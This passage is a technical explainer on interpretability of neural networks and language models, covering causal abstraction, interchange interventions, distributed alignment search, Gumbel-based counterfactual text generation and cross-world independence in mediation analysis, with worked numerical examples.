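The result is a readable algorithm that determines which number is larger and outputs it. It gives the same output as the network for every pair of inputs. Geiger and colleagues present it as a constructive abstraction, but the last step fails once we intervene on Y*. Suppose we run the network on 1 and 2, but give Y1 and Y2 the values they have for 7 and 2, which are 5 and 0. The network outputs ½(5 + 0 + 3) = 4. In the algorithm, the same intervention sets Y* to 1, so the output is x1, which is 1.

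The network uses the size of the difference between the inputs, which step 3 discarded. If we instead merge Y1 and Y2 by adding them, we get the gap between the two inputs, and the algorithm becomes Z = ½(x1 + x2 + gap). Under the same intervention, its output is ½(1 + 2 + 5) = 4, which matches the network. So the network computes the maximum from the sum and the gap, without ever selecting one of the inputs. Both algorithms find the maximum correctly, so only an intervention on the middle of the computation can distinguish them.

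Merging values that have the same effects is safe and can improve an explanation. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Naming a target's crimson colour as the cause of a peck is misleading, because the bird would also have pecked at a scarlet target.

### Interchange interventions

The test on the maximum network was an interchange intervention, which runs a base input but sets a variable to the value it takes on a source input. In a network, this is activation patching. Here the analyst also makes the same swap in the algorithm to get the output expected from the network.

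A blog post from Stanford AI Lab illustrates the procedure with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores their sum S1 in a particular neuron, and then adds the third. The base input is 1, 3, 5 and the source input is 4, 5, 6, so S1 is 4 on the base and 9 on the source. Swapping S1 in the algorithm gives 9 + 5 = 14. If copying the neuron's activation from the source run into the base run also gives 14, the hypothesis has passed one test. If the neuron held the sum of the last two numbers instead, the copy would give 1 + 11 = 12. Both algorithms add correctly, so their outputs are identical unless a value is swapped. An analyst can also swap several variables at once, each from its own source input.

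Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that come out as the algorithm predicts:

IIA = (tested swaps on which network and algorithm give the same output) ÷ (all tested swaps)

If the base and source are always the same input, no swap changes anything, and IIA is just the rate at which the network and algorithm agree. A network can be right on every input and still have a low IIA when the two inputs differ. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) says a perfect score on every variable shows that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and the algorithm. Experiments usually run only a sample of these interventions, and IIA compares only the final outputs. The score also needs a baseline, because guessing gives about 50% when a task has two equally common answers.

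Causal mediation analysis is a special case of this framework. Geiger and colleagues represent it as a high-level model with three variables in a chain, input → mediator → output. A component fits the chain if its pure indirect effect equals the total effect for every change of input. This would show that the input's entire effect on the output passes through the component, but the chain does not specify what the mediator represents. An algorithm with named variables must also correctly identify what each variable represents.

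### A worked example

In the hierarchical equality task, the input is four objects in two pairs. The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False if only one pair matches. Each object is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

Y1 = (X1 equals X2)

Y2 = (X3 equals X4)

Z = (Y1 equals Y2)

Geiger and colleagues built a network for this task by choosing the weights by hand. Each object enters as two numbers: (0.012, −0.301) for a pentagon, (−0.812, 0.456) for a square and (0.682, 0.333) for a triangle. The first layer has eight neurons. Neurons 1 to 4 subtract the numbers of the first two objects from each other, in both orders, and apply ReLU. Their sum, A, is the distance between the two objects, which is 0 if they match. Neurons 5 to 8 do the same for the other pair, and their sum is B. The rest of the network computes

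score = |A − B| − (1 − ε)(A + B)

where ε is a small positive number, say 0.1. A positive score means False, and anything else means True. (The published formula has these two labels the other way round.) If both pairs match, A and B are 0 and so is the score. If one pair matches, the score is ε times the other pair's distance, which is positive. If neither matches, A and B are of similar size, so |A − B| is small and the score is negative.

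The alignment matches Y1 with neurons 1 to 4 and Y2 with neurons 5 to 8, and ignores the neurons between these and the output. We define π for Y1 by running the network and the algorithm on every input and labeling each set of activations of neurons 1 to 4 with the value Y1 has on that input. If two inputs produced the same activations but different values of Y1, the alignment would fail at once.

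Now take (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) as the base and (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle) as the source, and swap Y2.

| | Base | Source | Base with Y2 from source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm: Y1 | True | False | True |
| Algorithm: Y2 | False | True | True |
| Algorithm: output | False | False | True |
| Network: neurons 1–4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.757, 0.824, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Network: neurons 5–8 | 1.494, 0, 0, 0.123 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
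| Network: score | 0.162 | 0.158 | 0 |
| Network: output | False | False | True |

The network's output matches the algorithm's. Both unpatched runs end in False, so the swap did not just copy the source's answer into the base run.

Swapping Y1 instead tests whether merging values was justified. The first pair now has a distance of 1.581 and the second 1.617. The algorithm treats both as "unequal" and outputs True. The network's score is 0.036 − 0.9 × 3.198, or about −2.84, so it also outputs True. The 0.036 difference between the distances is too small to change the output.

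The 81 possible inputs make 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources for swapping both variables. Geiger and colleagues published code that verifies the network and the algorithm match.

### Which values to swap in

The swaps used only activations that some input produces, which matters even in a network this small. Suppose we set neurons 5 to 8 so that B is 0.05, although no two of the objects are that close together. If the first pair matches, the score is 0.05 − 0.045 = 0.005 and the output is False, as if the second pair were unequal. If the objects in the first pair are 1.581 apart, the score is about 0.06 and the output is again False, but now as if the second pair were equal. So neither value of Y2 accounts for both outputs.

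Geiger and colleagues therefore leave π undefined for activations that no input produces. The algorithm implies nothing about how the network behaves on those activations, so that behavior is not evidence against it. The restriction applies to each group of neurons separately. In the equality network, if some input produces a given value for one group and some input produces a given value for the other, then a single input produces both, but this is not guaranteed in a larger network.

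### Degrees of abstraction

A network trained on a complex task is unlikely to satisfy an exact condition. To measure how close it comes, Geiger and colleagues ask the analyst to choose

- a similarity measure, which compares the translated result of an intervention on the network with the algorithm's result,
- a probability distribution over interventions, and
- a statistic, such as the average or the maximum, that turns the comparisons into one number.

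They illustrate this with a model that adds whole numbers and a coarser model that adds only multiples of ten, translating from the first to the second by rounding down to a multiple of ten. The detailed model adds 17 and 25 to get 42, which rounds down to 40, while the coarser model adds 10 and 20 to get 30. The results differ by 10 when the last digits add to ten or more, and otherwise they agree. This happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits, so the average error is 4.5.

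How closely the same two models appear to match also depends on the error measure and the test inputs. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses the maximum error, which is 10 here. The models match exactly in 55% of cases. If the test includes only numbers with a last digit below 5, they match perfectly by every measure.

IIA fixes two of the three choices. Its similarity measure is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they differ, and its statistic is the average. The analyst chooses the distribution of swaps, and this choice can determine the result. An IIA of 90% could mean that the algorithm fails occasionally on all kinds of input, or that it always fails on one kind that makes up a tenth of the test.

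Beckers and colleagues also prove that, for an approximate abstraction with a constructive map, one can alter the low-level model under a consistency condition so that the high-level model becomes an exact abstraction of it. The approximation then lies entirely in the difference between the original and altered low-level models.

### Features spread over many neurons

In the equality network, each variable had its own neurons. Trained networks need not be so tidy, and psychologists and computer scientists who studied neural networks in the 1980s already argued that one neuron can take part in representing several concepts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can mislead a test. Their example is a network that computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false:

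H1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2

H2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2

O = H1 + H2 − 1.8

The output is True if O is positive. This happens only when both inputs are 1, where O is 0.08, so the network is always right. The coefficients are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20°.

The algorithm stores p in V1 and q in V2, and outputs True if both are true. One possible alignment matches V1 with H1 and V2 with H2. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping V1 makes both variables true, so the algorithm outputs True. In the network, the same swap sets H1 to its source value of 0.60 and leaves H2 at 0.94. O is then −0.26, and the network outputs False. Matching V1 with H2 instead also fails on this swap.

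But suppose we turn the hidden layer back by 20° before making the swap:

Y1 = 0.94 H1 + 0.34 H2

Y2 = −0.34 H1 + 0.94 H2

Apart from rounding, Y1 equals x1 and Y2 equals x2. On the base, (Y1, Y2) is (0, 1), and replacing Y1 with its value from the source changes the pair to (1, 1). Rotating this pair forward again gives H1 = 0.60 and H2 = 1.28, so O is 0.08 and the output is True. The algorithm did describe the network, and the earlier tests failed because they used the neurons as the axes.

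A rotation loses no information, since we can undo it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call a reversible change of variables like this a bijective translation. It redescribes the network at the same level of detail, and the definition of constructive abstraction applies to the redescribed network without change.

### Distributed alignment search

With two neurons, one can find the right angle by inspection. A layer of a language model has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which allow too many possible alignments to check, even without rotations. Geiger, Wu and colleagues estimate that trying every set of 32 neurons out of 768 would take about 2 × 10^58 seconds. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), took 1,105 seconds in the same comparison because it learns the rotation by gradient descent.

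Before the search, the analyst chooses a layer and position in the network, a variable of the algorithm, and a number k of coordinates to hold that variable. The search starts from an arbitrary rotation R and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a base and a source input. Swap the variable in the algorithm and record the output, which becomes the target.
2. Run the network on both inputs and record the activation vectors at the chosen place, h_b for the base and h_s for the source.
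3. Rotate both vectors with R.
4. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
5. Rotate the result back, put it into the base run and compute the rest of the network.
6. Compare the network's output with the target, and adjust R slightly to bring them closer.

Steps 3 to 5 put the following vector into the base run:

h* = R⁻¹(P₀ R h_b + P₁ R h_s)

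P₁ keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero, while P₀ does the opposite. The loss that the search minimises is

loss(R) = Σ CE(network's output with h*, algorithm's output after the swap)

The sum runs over the pairs of base and source inputs. CE is cross-entropy, here the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the algorithm's answer. It is near zero when that probability is near one and grows as the probability falls. The search minimises cross-entropy because IIA only counts matches and so has no useful gradient.

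When an algorithm has several variables, each variable gets its own block of coordinates and can have its own source input. The remaining coordinates keep their values from the base input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes them as holding activity irrelevant to the algorithm.

DAS changes only R. The network's weights, the algorithm, the layer, the position, the block sizes and the translation of inputs and outputs all stay fixed. Interchange intervention training, which the Stanford AI Lab post also describes, uses the same kind of swap to change the network until it fits the algorithm. Because DAS doesn't change the network, a high score depends on structure that was there before the search.

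The analyst still has to choose the block sizes, usually by trying several. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) automates this step with Boundless DAS, which gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 and learns the weights together with the rotation. Each weight sets how much of the coordinate's value comes from the source. A distributed interchange intervention can use any reversible map, including a non-linear one, but rotations are much easier to learn.

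A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one. Gradient descent can settle on a poor rotation, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran each search three times from different starting points and kept the best result. A search may also fail because the variable is in another layer, needs more coordinates or is represented non-linearly. A successful search still needs to be checked by measuring IIA on new swaps, because R was fitted to the training swaps.

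Even perfect IIA on new swaps can mislead about what a block of coordinates contains. If the equality network had an extra layer that only copied the eight input numbers, swapping the copies of the first two objects would also change whether the first pair matches. IIA for Y1 would therefore be 100% at this layer, although the network would not yet have compared anything. Geiger, Wu and colleagues test for this by freezing the learned rotation and learning a second one inside the block. If part of the block carries the identity of a single object, the block contains the information being compared and not just the result of the comparison.

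### Testing by resampling

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests a hypothesis about a network by replacing activations with those from other inputs. If the hypothesis is right, certain replacements should not change the network's behaviour. The method makes all of these replacements together and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

The procedure works backwards from the output, replacing activations as it goes. If the hypothesis gives a connection no role, the procedure takes the replacement activation from a random input. If the hypothesis matches a component to a variable of the algorithm, the procedure takes the replacement from a random input that gives the variable the same value as the base input does. It then applies the same rules to the activations that feed into each replaced component, until it reaches the start of the network.

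In the equality example, with (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) as the base, neurons 1 to 4 can take their activations from any input whose first pair matches, and neurons 5 to 8 from any input whose second pair does not. The output should stay False, and it does. If the hypothesis were instead that neurons 1 to 4 record whether the first object is a pentagon, their activations could come from an input that starts with a pentagon and a square. The output would then change to True, which would count against the hypothesis.

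Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing uses the algorithm only to select the replacement inputs and never intervenes on it. Causal scrubbing tests whether the network's output stays the same while the algorithm's variables keep their values. An interchange intervention can also change a variable's value, which tests whether the network produces the new output that the algorithm predicts.

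## Counterfactuals for text the model has sampled

The tests so far compare outputs that a single forward pass determines, but sampled text also depends on random draws. To find out what a model would have written in place of a given sentence if one of its components had been different, we have to change that component and keep the draws the same.

Rerunning a model after an edit draws new random numbers, which can
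also change the text. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with a model that gives its favourite colour as blue and adds that this is the colour of the sea. If we change "blue" to "purple" and let the model continue, it might write "Thanks for asking". But a second run might have continued that way after "blue" too, so we can't tell whether the change of colour made the difference. Resetting the random seed doesn't help, because the new run starts partway through the answer and its random numbers no longer line up with the same tokens. Many reruns would show how the model generally writes after the edit, which answers a question about an intervention, but not the counterfactual question of how this particular text would have continued.

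### Sampling as a choice with noise

To keep the draws fixed, we need a sampler that takes its noise as an input. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, use a known method called the Gumbel-max trick. At each position t, every token w in the vocabulary gets its own random number u_t(w). The sampler adds this to the token's logit ℓ_t(w) and picks the largest total:

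token at t = the w with the largest ℓ_t(w) + u_t(w)

The random numbers are independent and come from the standard Gumbel distribution. Each can be computed as −log(−log V), where V is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With this noise, the sampler picks each token with exactly its softmax probability, so its output has the same distribution as ordinary sampling. But all the randomness is now in the numbers u, which serve as background variables in the SCM, so fixing them determines the text.

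The counterfactual text follows from the same rule, with the edited model's logits ℓ* and the old noise:

counterfactual token at t = the w with the largest ℓ*_t(w) + u_t(w)

The edited model conditions on the tokens it has already sampled, so one changed token can alter all later logits. The edit can be to the weights, activations or prompt.

### Inferring the noise from the text

Chatzi and colleagues, who worked independently of Ravfogel and colleagues, save the noise while the model writes. They store the state of the random number generator at each token and regenerate the noise from it later, which costs almost nothing. Ravfogel and colleagues wanted counterfactuals for text whose noise nobody saved. Their method, hindsight Gumbel sampling, infers noise that could have produced the text:

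1. Run the original model over the text and record the logits at every position.
2. At each position, draw the winning total M from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Σ exp ℓ_t(w), where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The noise of the token in the text is M minus its logit.
3. For every other token, draw a total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit and cut off at M, so that it cannot beat the winner. Subtract the logit to get the noise.
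4. Run the edited model from the prompt, adding the inferred noise to its logits and picking the largest total each time. If the new text outlasts the original, draw fresh noise for the extra positions.

Step 2 works because the size of the largest total is independent of which token has it. Steps 1 to 3 perform abduction for a sampled text, and step 4 performs action and prediction. Replaying the inferred noise through the unedited model always returns the original text, so any difference in the new text comes from the edit.

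Many noise values are consistent with one text, so inferring the noise repeatedly gives a range of counterfactual texts, whereas saved noise gives only one. *Gumbel Distillation for Parallel Text Generation* (2026) proves that each inferred noise value has the standard Gumbel distribution once we average over the tokens the model might have sampled. So if we draw many original texts and compute a counterfactual for each, the counterfactuals have the same distribution as fresh output from the edited model.

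### A case with two tokens

Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B. The original model gives A a probability of 0.6, and the edited model gives it 0.3. We can use the logarithms of the probabilities as logits, since shifting all logits by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities.

Suppose the original text had A, and step 2 draws a winning total of 0.20. A's logit is log 0.6 = −0.51, so its noise is 0.71. If step 3 draws a total of −0.50 for B, B's noise is 0.42. In the edited model, A's total is log 0.3 + 0.71 = −0.49 and B's is log 0.7 + 0.42 = 0.06, so the token changes to B. If step 3 had drawn −1.50 for B, B's total in the edited model would be −0.94, and the token would stay A.

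The probabilities depend on the difference between A's noise and B's. The original model picks A if the difference exceeds log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, which happens 60% of the time. The edited model picks A if it exceeds log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, which happens 30% of the time. Any difference above 0.85 is also above −0.41, so when the original model picked A, the edited model picks A with probability 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. When the original model picked B, the edited model always picks B.

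A different sampler orders the tokens from most to least probable, assigns each an interval between 0 and 1 whose length is its probability, and picks the token whose interval contains a uniform random number. In the original model, A covers 0 to 0.6 and B covers 0.6 to 1. In the edited model, B comes first and covers 0 to 0.7, and A covers 0.7 to 1. If the text had A, the random number was below 0.6, and the same number always gives B in the edited model. If the text had B, the number was between 0.6 and 1, so the token changes to A with probability 3/4.

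| Sampler | Chance of A if the text had A | Chance of A if the text had B | Overall chance of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel noise, replayed | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Likeliest token first, replayed | 0 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| New noise (a rerun) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If we ran both models a million times, we would learn only that A has a probability of 0.6 in one and 0.3 in the other. If x and y are the two chances in a row of the table, then 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.3, which has a valid y for any x from 0 to 0.5. We therefore can't identify the counterfactual from interventions, even though we know every weight in the network. We also need to know how the sampler turns probabilities into a token.

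### Reasons for choosing Gumbel noise

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, faced this problem when trying to estimate how individual patients would have fared under a different treatment policy. They proposed a condition called counterfactual stability, under which the outcome can change from i to j only if the intervention multiplied j's probability by a larger factor than i's. Sampling with Gumbel noise satisfies this condition because, when the noise is held fixed, the outcome can change from i to j only if j's logit rises relative to i's.

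With two outcomes, stability leaves only one answer, the 0.5 and 0 of the example. With more outcomes, it rules out some strange answers but can still leave more than one. In a four-outcome example from Oberst and Sontag, the probabilities change from 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and we consider the case where the original outcome was the second. If the sampler lays the outcomes along a line in numerical order, the counterfactual outcome is the third. Stability excludes this result because the third outcome became less likely and the second did not. If the sampler swaps the last two outcomes on the line, the counterfactual outcome is the fourth. Under Gumbel noise, the second outcome stays with a probability of about 77% and otherwise becomes the fourth. Another coupling of the two distributions always keeps the second outcome, and it also satisfies stability.

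Ravfogel and colleagues therefore assume that the sampler follows a model of choice that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. In this model, each option has a fixed score plus independent noise from one common distribution, and the chooser picks the option with the highest total. If a sampler works this way and produces softmax probabilities over more than two tokens, its noise must be Gumbel noise. Ravfogel and colleagues rightly describe their use of Thurstone as an appeal to precedent, since nothing in a transformer's weights implies that its sampler adds separate noise to each token's score.

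The sampler is software, though, so its owner can make the assumption true. Chatzi and colleagues do this by building the Gumbel mechanism into the sampler and saving its noise, so their counterfactuals are facts about a system that exists. For text from another sampler, hindsight sampling shows what would have happened if a Gumbel sampler had produced it.

Chatzi and colleagues also tried inverse transform sampling, which lays out the vocabulary in a fixed order and uses one uniform number per token. They had Llama 3 8B-Instruct answer 2,000 questions. For each answer, they replaced a random token in the first half and regenerated the rest, then separately did the same for the second half. Under both mechanisms, text generated with the original noise was closer to the original answer than text generated with new noise. Replaying the noise also kept the text closer to the original with Gumbel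 noise than with inverse transform sampling. We would expect this from stability, but it is not evidence that Gumbel counterfactuals are the right ones.

Reusing the saved noise does not always preserve the text that follows an edit. Chatzi and colleagues changed only the name of a captain in a story, from Lyra to Maeve. The new version matched the original for a few sentences, until the captain sighted a legendary island. The original ended with Lyra regretting that she had lost her crew and family for riches, while the new version ended with Maeve reunited with her lost love.

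The mechanism can also be trained. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) presents a more flexible family of Gumbel samplers, whose parameters can be fitted so that estimated effects vary less from case to case. Sinnott, Karimi and Kohandel (2026), in *TACC*, measured how much choosing the wrong mechanism increases counterfactual error, using simulated systems outside language modelling with known counterfactuals. The wrong mechanism could fit the data just as well, but it made the error three to nine times as large, and more data did not reduce the error. Gumbel noise was a wrong choice for ordered categories, such as credit-risk tiers, because it treats all categories symmetrically.

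### Side effects of editing a model

Ravfogel and colleagues used hindsight sampling to test whether common ways of changing a model affect only what they are meant to affect. If an edit moves the Louvre to Rome, a sentence about a moth should stay the same. They tested three kinds of change in GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B:

- Knowledge editing. A method called MEMIT alters MLP weights to change a stored fact. One edit to GPT2-XL moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome, and another moved the koala's habitat from Australia to New Zealand. Ravfogel and colleagues could not get MEMIT to work on Llama.
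- Steering, which changes activations during the forward pass. One version pushed Llama towards truthful answers. Another, applied to both models, transformed activations so that those for men's biographies got the mean and covariance of those for women's.
- Instruction tuning. Here they compared Llama 3 8B with the version that its developer had trained to follow instructions.

For each pair of models, they took the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences and had the original model continue them for up to 25 tokens. They inferred the noise, replayed it through the changed model and measured the edit distance, the share of the text that must change to turn one version into the other.

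MEMIT had the smallest side effects, with an edit distance of 10–15%. This figure seems to average many unchanged sentences with a few that changed a lot. For each MEMIT edit, four of the five random examples were identical to the original. The exception for the koala edit began "Naarda plenirena is a species". The species was native to Mexico and Central America in the original text, but to Switzerland and Italy after the edit. Both edits to GPT2-XL concern where things are found, so the koala edit could plausibly have affected another animal's habitat, though one sentence is weak evidence for this.

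Steering and instruction tuning changed more. When Ravfogel and colleagues steered GPT2-XL on gender, all five examples changed, including one about a teachers' event. After instruction tuning, a text that had explained "conchiolins" as another name for peyote described them as eggshell proteins instead.

It is harder to say how much of this counts as a side effect. Instruction tuning is meant to change how a model writes, so changes to ordinary sentences are expected. The edit distance also mixes the size of an edit with its knock-on effects, since one different token changes the context for every later one. The noise is also tied to token positions, so if the edited model adds a word early on, the noise that favoured the original's tenth token still favours it in tenth place, where it may no longer fit. Two edits that disturb the logits equally could therefore get different distances, depending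 on how early the first token changes.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested sentences that the Louvre edit was supposed to change. They collected 75 texts from the original GPT2-XL that mentioned both the Louvre and Paris. In the counterfactual versions, 54.6% placed the Louvre in Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. Other details also changed, as in one text where a visitor to Paris originally explored "the museum" and its artwork, but in the counterfactual visited Rome and explored the city's historical attractions. Such changes could be side effects of the edit or follow from associations the model already had with Rome.

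The 45.4% is not the rate at which the edit fails on new text, because Ravfogel and colleagues selected texts that mentioned Paris, and the noise inferred from such texts favours "Paris". Similarly, a text that had A in the two-token case kept it half the time, although the edited model chose A only 30% of the time. Three of the thirteen prompts also already contained the word "Paris".

### Keeping tokens or keeping meanings

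Replaying the noise makes the tokens of the original text more likely in the new one, even if they mean something different there. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) object to this in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, using an example from a text adventure. A model meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. We ask what it would have done if it had met a lion, where option 2 is to face the animal. Replaying the noise makes option 2 more likely, so the model's cautious choice with the bear counts as evidence that it would have been reckless with the lion.

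They propose putting a variable for the meaning of the output, such as "cautious", between the two cases. Their method infers the noise behind that variable, predicts the variable's value in the new situation and then picks an output to match. They compared it with token-level replay on 250 biographies generated by GPT2-XL, using the same kind of gender steering as Ravfogel and colleagues. The person's most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with token-level replay and in 4% with their method.

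The comparison does not show that the second figure is closer to the truth. Pona and colleagues chose profession as the variable to carry over, so their method should keep it stable. If gender steering does push the model towards other professions, an auditor would want to see that, and a method that preserves the profession would hide much of it. Token-level replay seems the better tool for finding side effects of an edit. The objection is strong for questions about an agent's choices in a new situation, as with the lion.

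### Replayed noise in student writing

In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) use hindsight sampling to rewrite a student's text so that it would earn a different score while staying close to the original. They infer noise from the student's text with a language model, then replay that noise with a prompt that specifies the new score. They multiply the noise by a factor β, and a higher β keeps the result closer to the original.

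They tested this on school students' summaries of reading passages and on essays by university students learning English. Similarity was 1 minus the edit distance. Validity was the agreement between the requested score and a separate grading model's score, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. With an untrained Llama 3.1 8B, replaying the noise raised similarity on the summaries from 0.31 to 0.56 and barely changed validity, which was below 0.2 either way. After they trained the model on student writing and scores, replay raised similarity from 0.32 to 0.39 and lowered validity from 0.69 to 0.67. Both changes were larger on the essays, where similarity rose from 0.22 to 0.48 and validity fell from 0.61 to 0.40.

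Four teachers each compared 50 pairs of rewritten summaries. In each pair, one summary came from this method and the other from a prompt that asked for minimal edits. The teachers judged the replayed version more similar to the student's text in 64 comparisons and the prompted version more similar in 39, with 97 ties. They found the two about equally useful.

The noise has less effect on its own than these results suggest. With β = 1 and no training, similarity was 0.61 when the prompt included the student's text and 0.33 when it did not, about what the minimal-edit prompt achieved without any replay.

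The study is also an indirect test of counterfactuals. No language model wrote the students' texts, and McNichols and colleagues describe their results as counterfactuals under a stand-in model, not under the true writing process. Their shortcut for inferring the noise always produces noise that reproduces the text, but it does not sample from the exact distribution that hindsight sampling uses. In their main comparisons, they also set β to 0.1 for the summaries and 0.05 for the essays, which makes the noise so weak that even the original model and prompt might not reproduce the student's text.

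## How the assumptions differ

Counterfactuals for sampled text depend on an assumption about the sampler that nobody can check against the model's outputs. Mediation analysis and causal abstraction avoid this assumption by comparing scores from single forward passes, but they depend on other choices.

| | Causal mediation analysis | Causal abstraction | Counterfactuals for sampled text |
|---|---|---|---|
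| Question | How much of an effect passes through this component? | Does this algorithm describe how the network gets its answers? | How would this text have read if the model or prompt had been different? |
| Who chooses the variables | The analyst picks components | The analyst writes the algorithm; a search may find the matching activations | The analyst picks the edit; the tokens and their noise come with the text |
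| Replacement values | The component's activation on a second prompt | Activations of the matched part on source inputs | The edit itself, with the old noise |
| Interactions | Allowed, but the effect then depends on the direction of patching | The algorithm has to predict them | Included, because the whole edited model runs |
| Noise | None | None | Saved during sampling, or inferred under an assumed sampler |
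| What a positive result supports | The component affects this score between these prompts | The algorithm predicts the tested swaps | This text would have changed in this way under this sampler |

Mediation analysts choose where to patch but make no claim about what the patched head represents. Causal abstraction does involve such a claim, so researchers must first propose an algorithm. Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that distributed alignment search needs a hypothesis in advance, and that a low score doesn't show how the hypothesis is wrong. A counterfactual for sampled text needs no internal variables. Ravfogel and colleagues could compare a model with its instruction-tuned version, but such a comparison can't identify which component made the difference.

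The approaches also handle interactions differently. In mediation analysis, a component that interacts with the rest of the network gets different scores from noising and denoising. In causal abstraction, the algorithm can include the interaction. For example, if the algorithm outputs True only when p and q are both true, changing p should affect the output only when q is true, and the swaps test whether this holds in the network.

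A positive patching result doesn't rule out that other components could have done the same job. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post about choosing between candidate circuits, describes a toy experiment in which several circuits tied with perfect scores when the experimenters patched the circuits themselves. Patching everything outside the circuit identified one set of components, but versions of that set with different connections still tied. Causal abstraction has a similar weakness, since a high IIA doesn't rule out other algorithms or alignments. A theorem discussed later shows how serious this becomes when the alignment map can be any function.

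### Three uses of "counterfactual"

Researchers use the word "counterfactual" for three things, and they can compute some of them more easily than others.

One meaning of "counterfactual" is a contrasting prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, for example, call the altered prompt in a pair the counterfactual prompt. Running it takes an ordinary forward pass, so the network really produces every activation involved. Some researchers reserve the word for prompts whose right answer differs from the original's. Mueller finds this too narrow and applies the word to any activation that a component would not naturally take on the given input, including zeros and dataset averages.

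A deterministic forward pass can be put in a mixed state, such as Y(a, M(a′)), where one component takes its value from the corrupted prompt and everything that bypasses it takes its value from the clean one. We can compute this state exactly, even if no prompt produces it.

The third is a retrospective claim about one sampled output, such as "this story would have ended differently if the captain had had another name." Computing the answer exactly requires both the weights and a saved record of the sampler's noise. Without that record, the answer depends on an assumed sampling mechanism.

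### Independence across worlds

The mixed state is the difficult case in medicine. In the earlier example of the drug that causes headaches, half of all patients might take aspirin when they are not on the drug. A trial that randomly assigns both the drug and aspirin might then find that patients on the drug recover half the time, with or without aspirin. How many would recover on the drug if each took only as much aspirin as they would have taken off the drug?

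The trial's results are consistent with any answer from none to all. If the patients who take aspirin when untreated are exactly those who, on the drug, recover only with aspirin, and the others recover only without it, then everyone recovers. If instead the first group recovers only without aspirin and the others only with it, nobody recovers. The trial's results are the same in both cases because no patient is observed both on and off the drug.

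To get a single answer, epidemiologists usually assume cross-world independence. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, state it as

Y(a, m) is independent of M(a′), for every value m

In the example, this means that how a patient would respond to aspirin while on the drug is unrelated to whether they would take it while off the drug. Together with more ordinary assumptions, such as random assignment, it gives

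average of Y(a, M(a′)) = Σ (average of Y given a and m) × (probability of m given a′)

Summing over the values of m gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that Pearl regarded the assumption as what had been missing to combine the results of separate experiments on the mediator and the outcome. Without the assumption, we can only calculate bounds, which here are 0% and 100%.

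No ordinary experiment can test the assumption. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) gives this as the main criticism of it, and *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) calls it the most controversial independence assumption in mediation analysis. A test would require a crossover trial in which each patient started the second treatment in exactly the same state as the first.

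Researchers often defend this assumption by arguing that the treatment doesn't affect anything that influences both the mediator and the outcome, as pneumonia does in the AZT example. Andrews and Didelez show that this isn't sufficient. They imagine a study of how much knee replacement improves quality of life by making people walk faster. A hypothetical gene damages the knee joint and slows walking, but only in people without surgery, since it can't harm an artificial joint. The same gene causes worse scars after surgery, which lowers quality of life. Within either group, the gene never affects both walking speed and quality of life, so the data from each group don't reveal a problem. But the people who would walk slowly without surgery would also scar badly with it, so the assumption fails.

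An analyst of a transformer can run the trial that the epidemiologist can't. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, refer to the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that nobody can observe what two different treatments would have done to the same person at the same time. They point out that we can compute a network's output for the same sentence under any intervention. For one pair of prompts, M(a′) is a recorded vector and Y(a, m) is a fixed function of m. Neither is random, so the two can't be correlated.

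Cross-world independence would usually be false across a dataset, because a component's value on the corrupted prompt and the network's response to that component both depend on what the prompt is about. Interpreters don't need this assumption as long as they take both activations from matched prompts. If they instead patch in activations from randomly chosen corrupted prompts, they get the quantity in the epidemiologists' formula, which is generally a different number.

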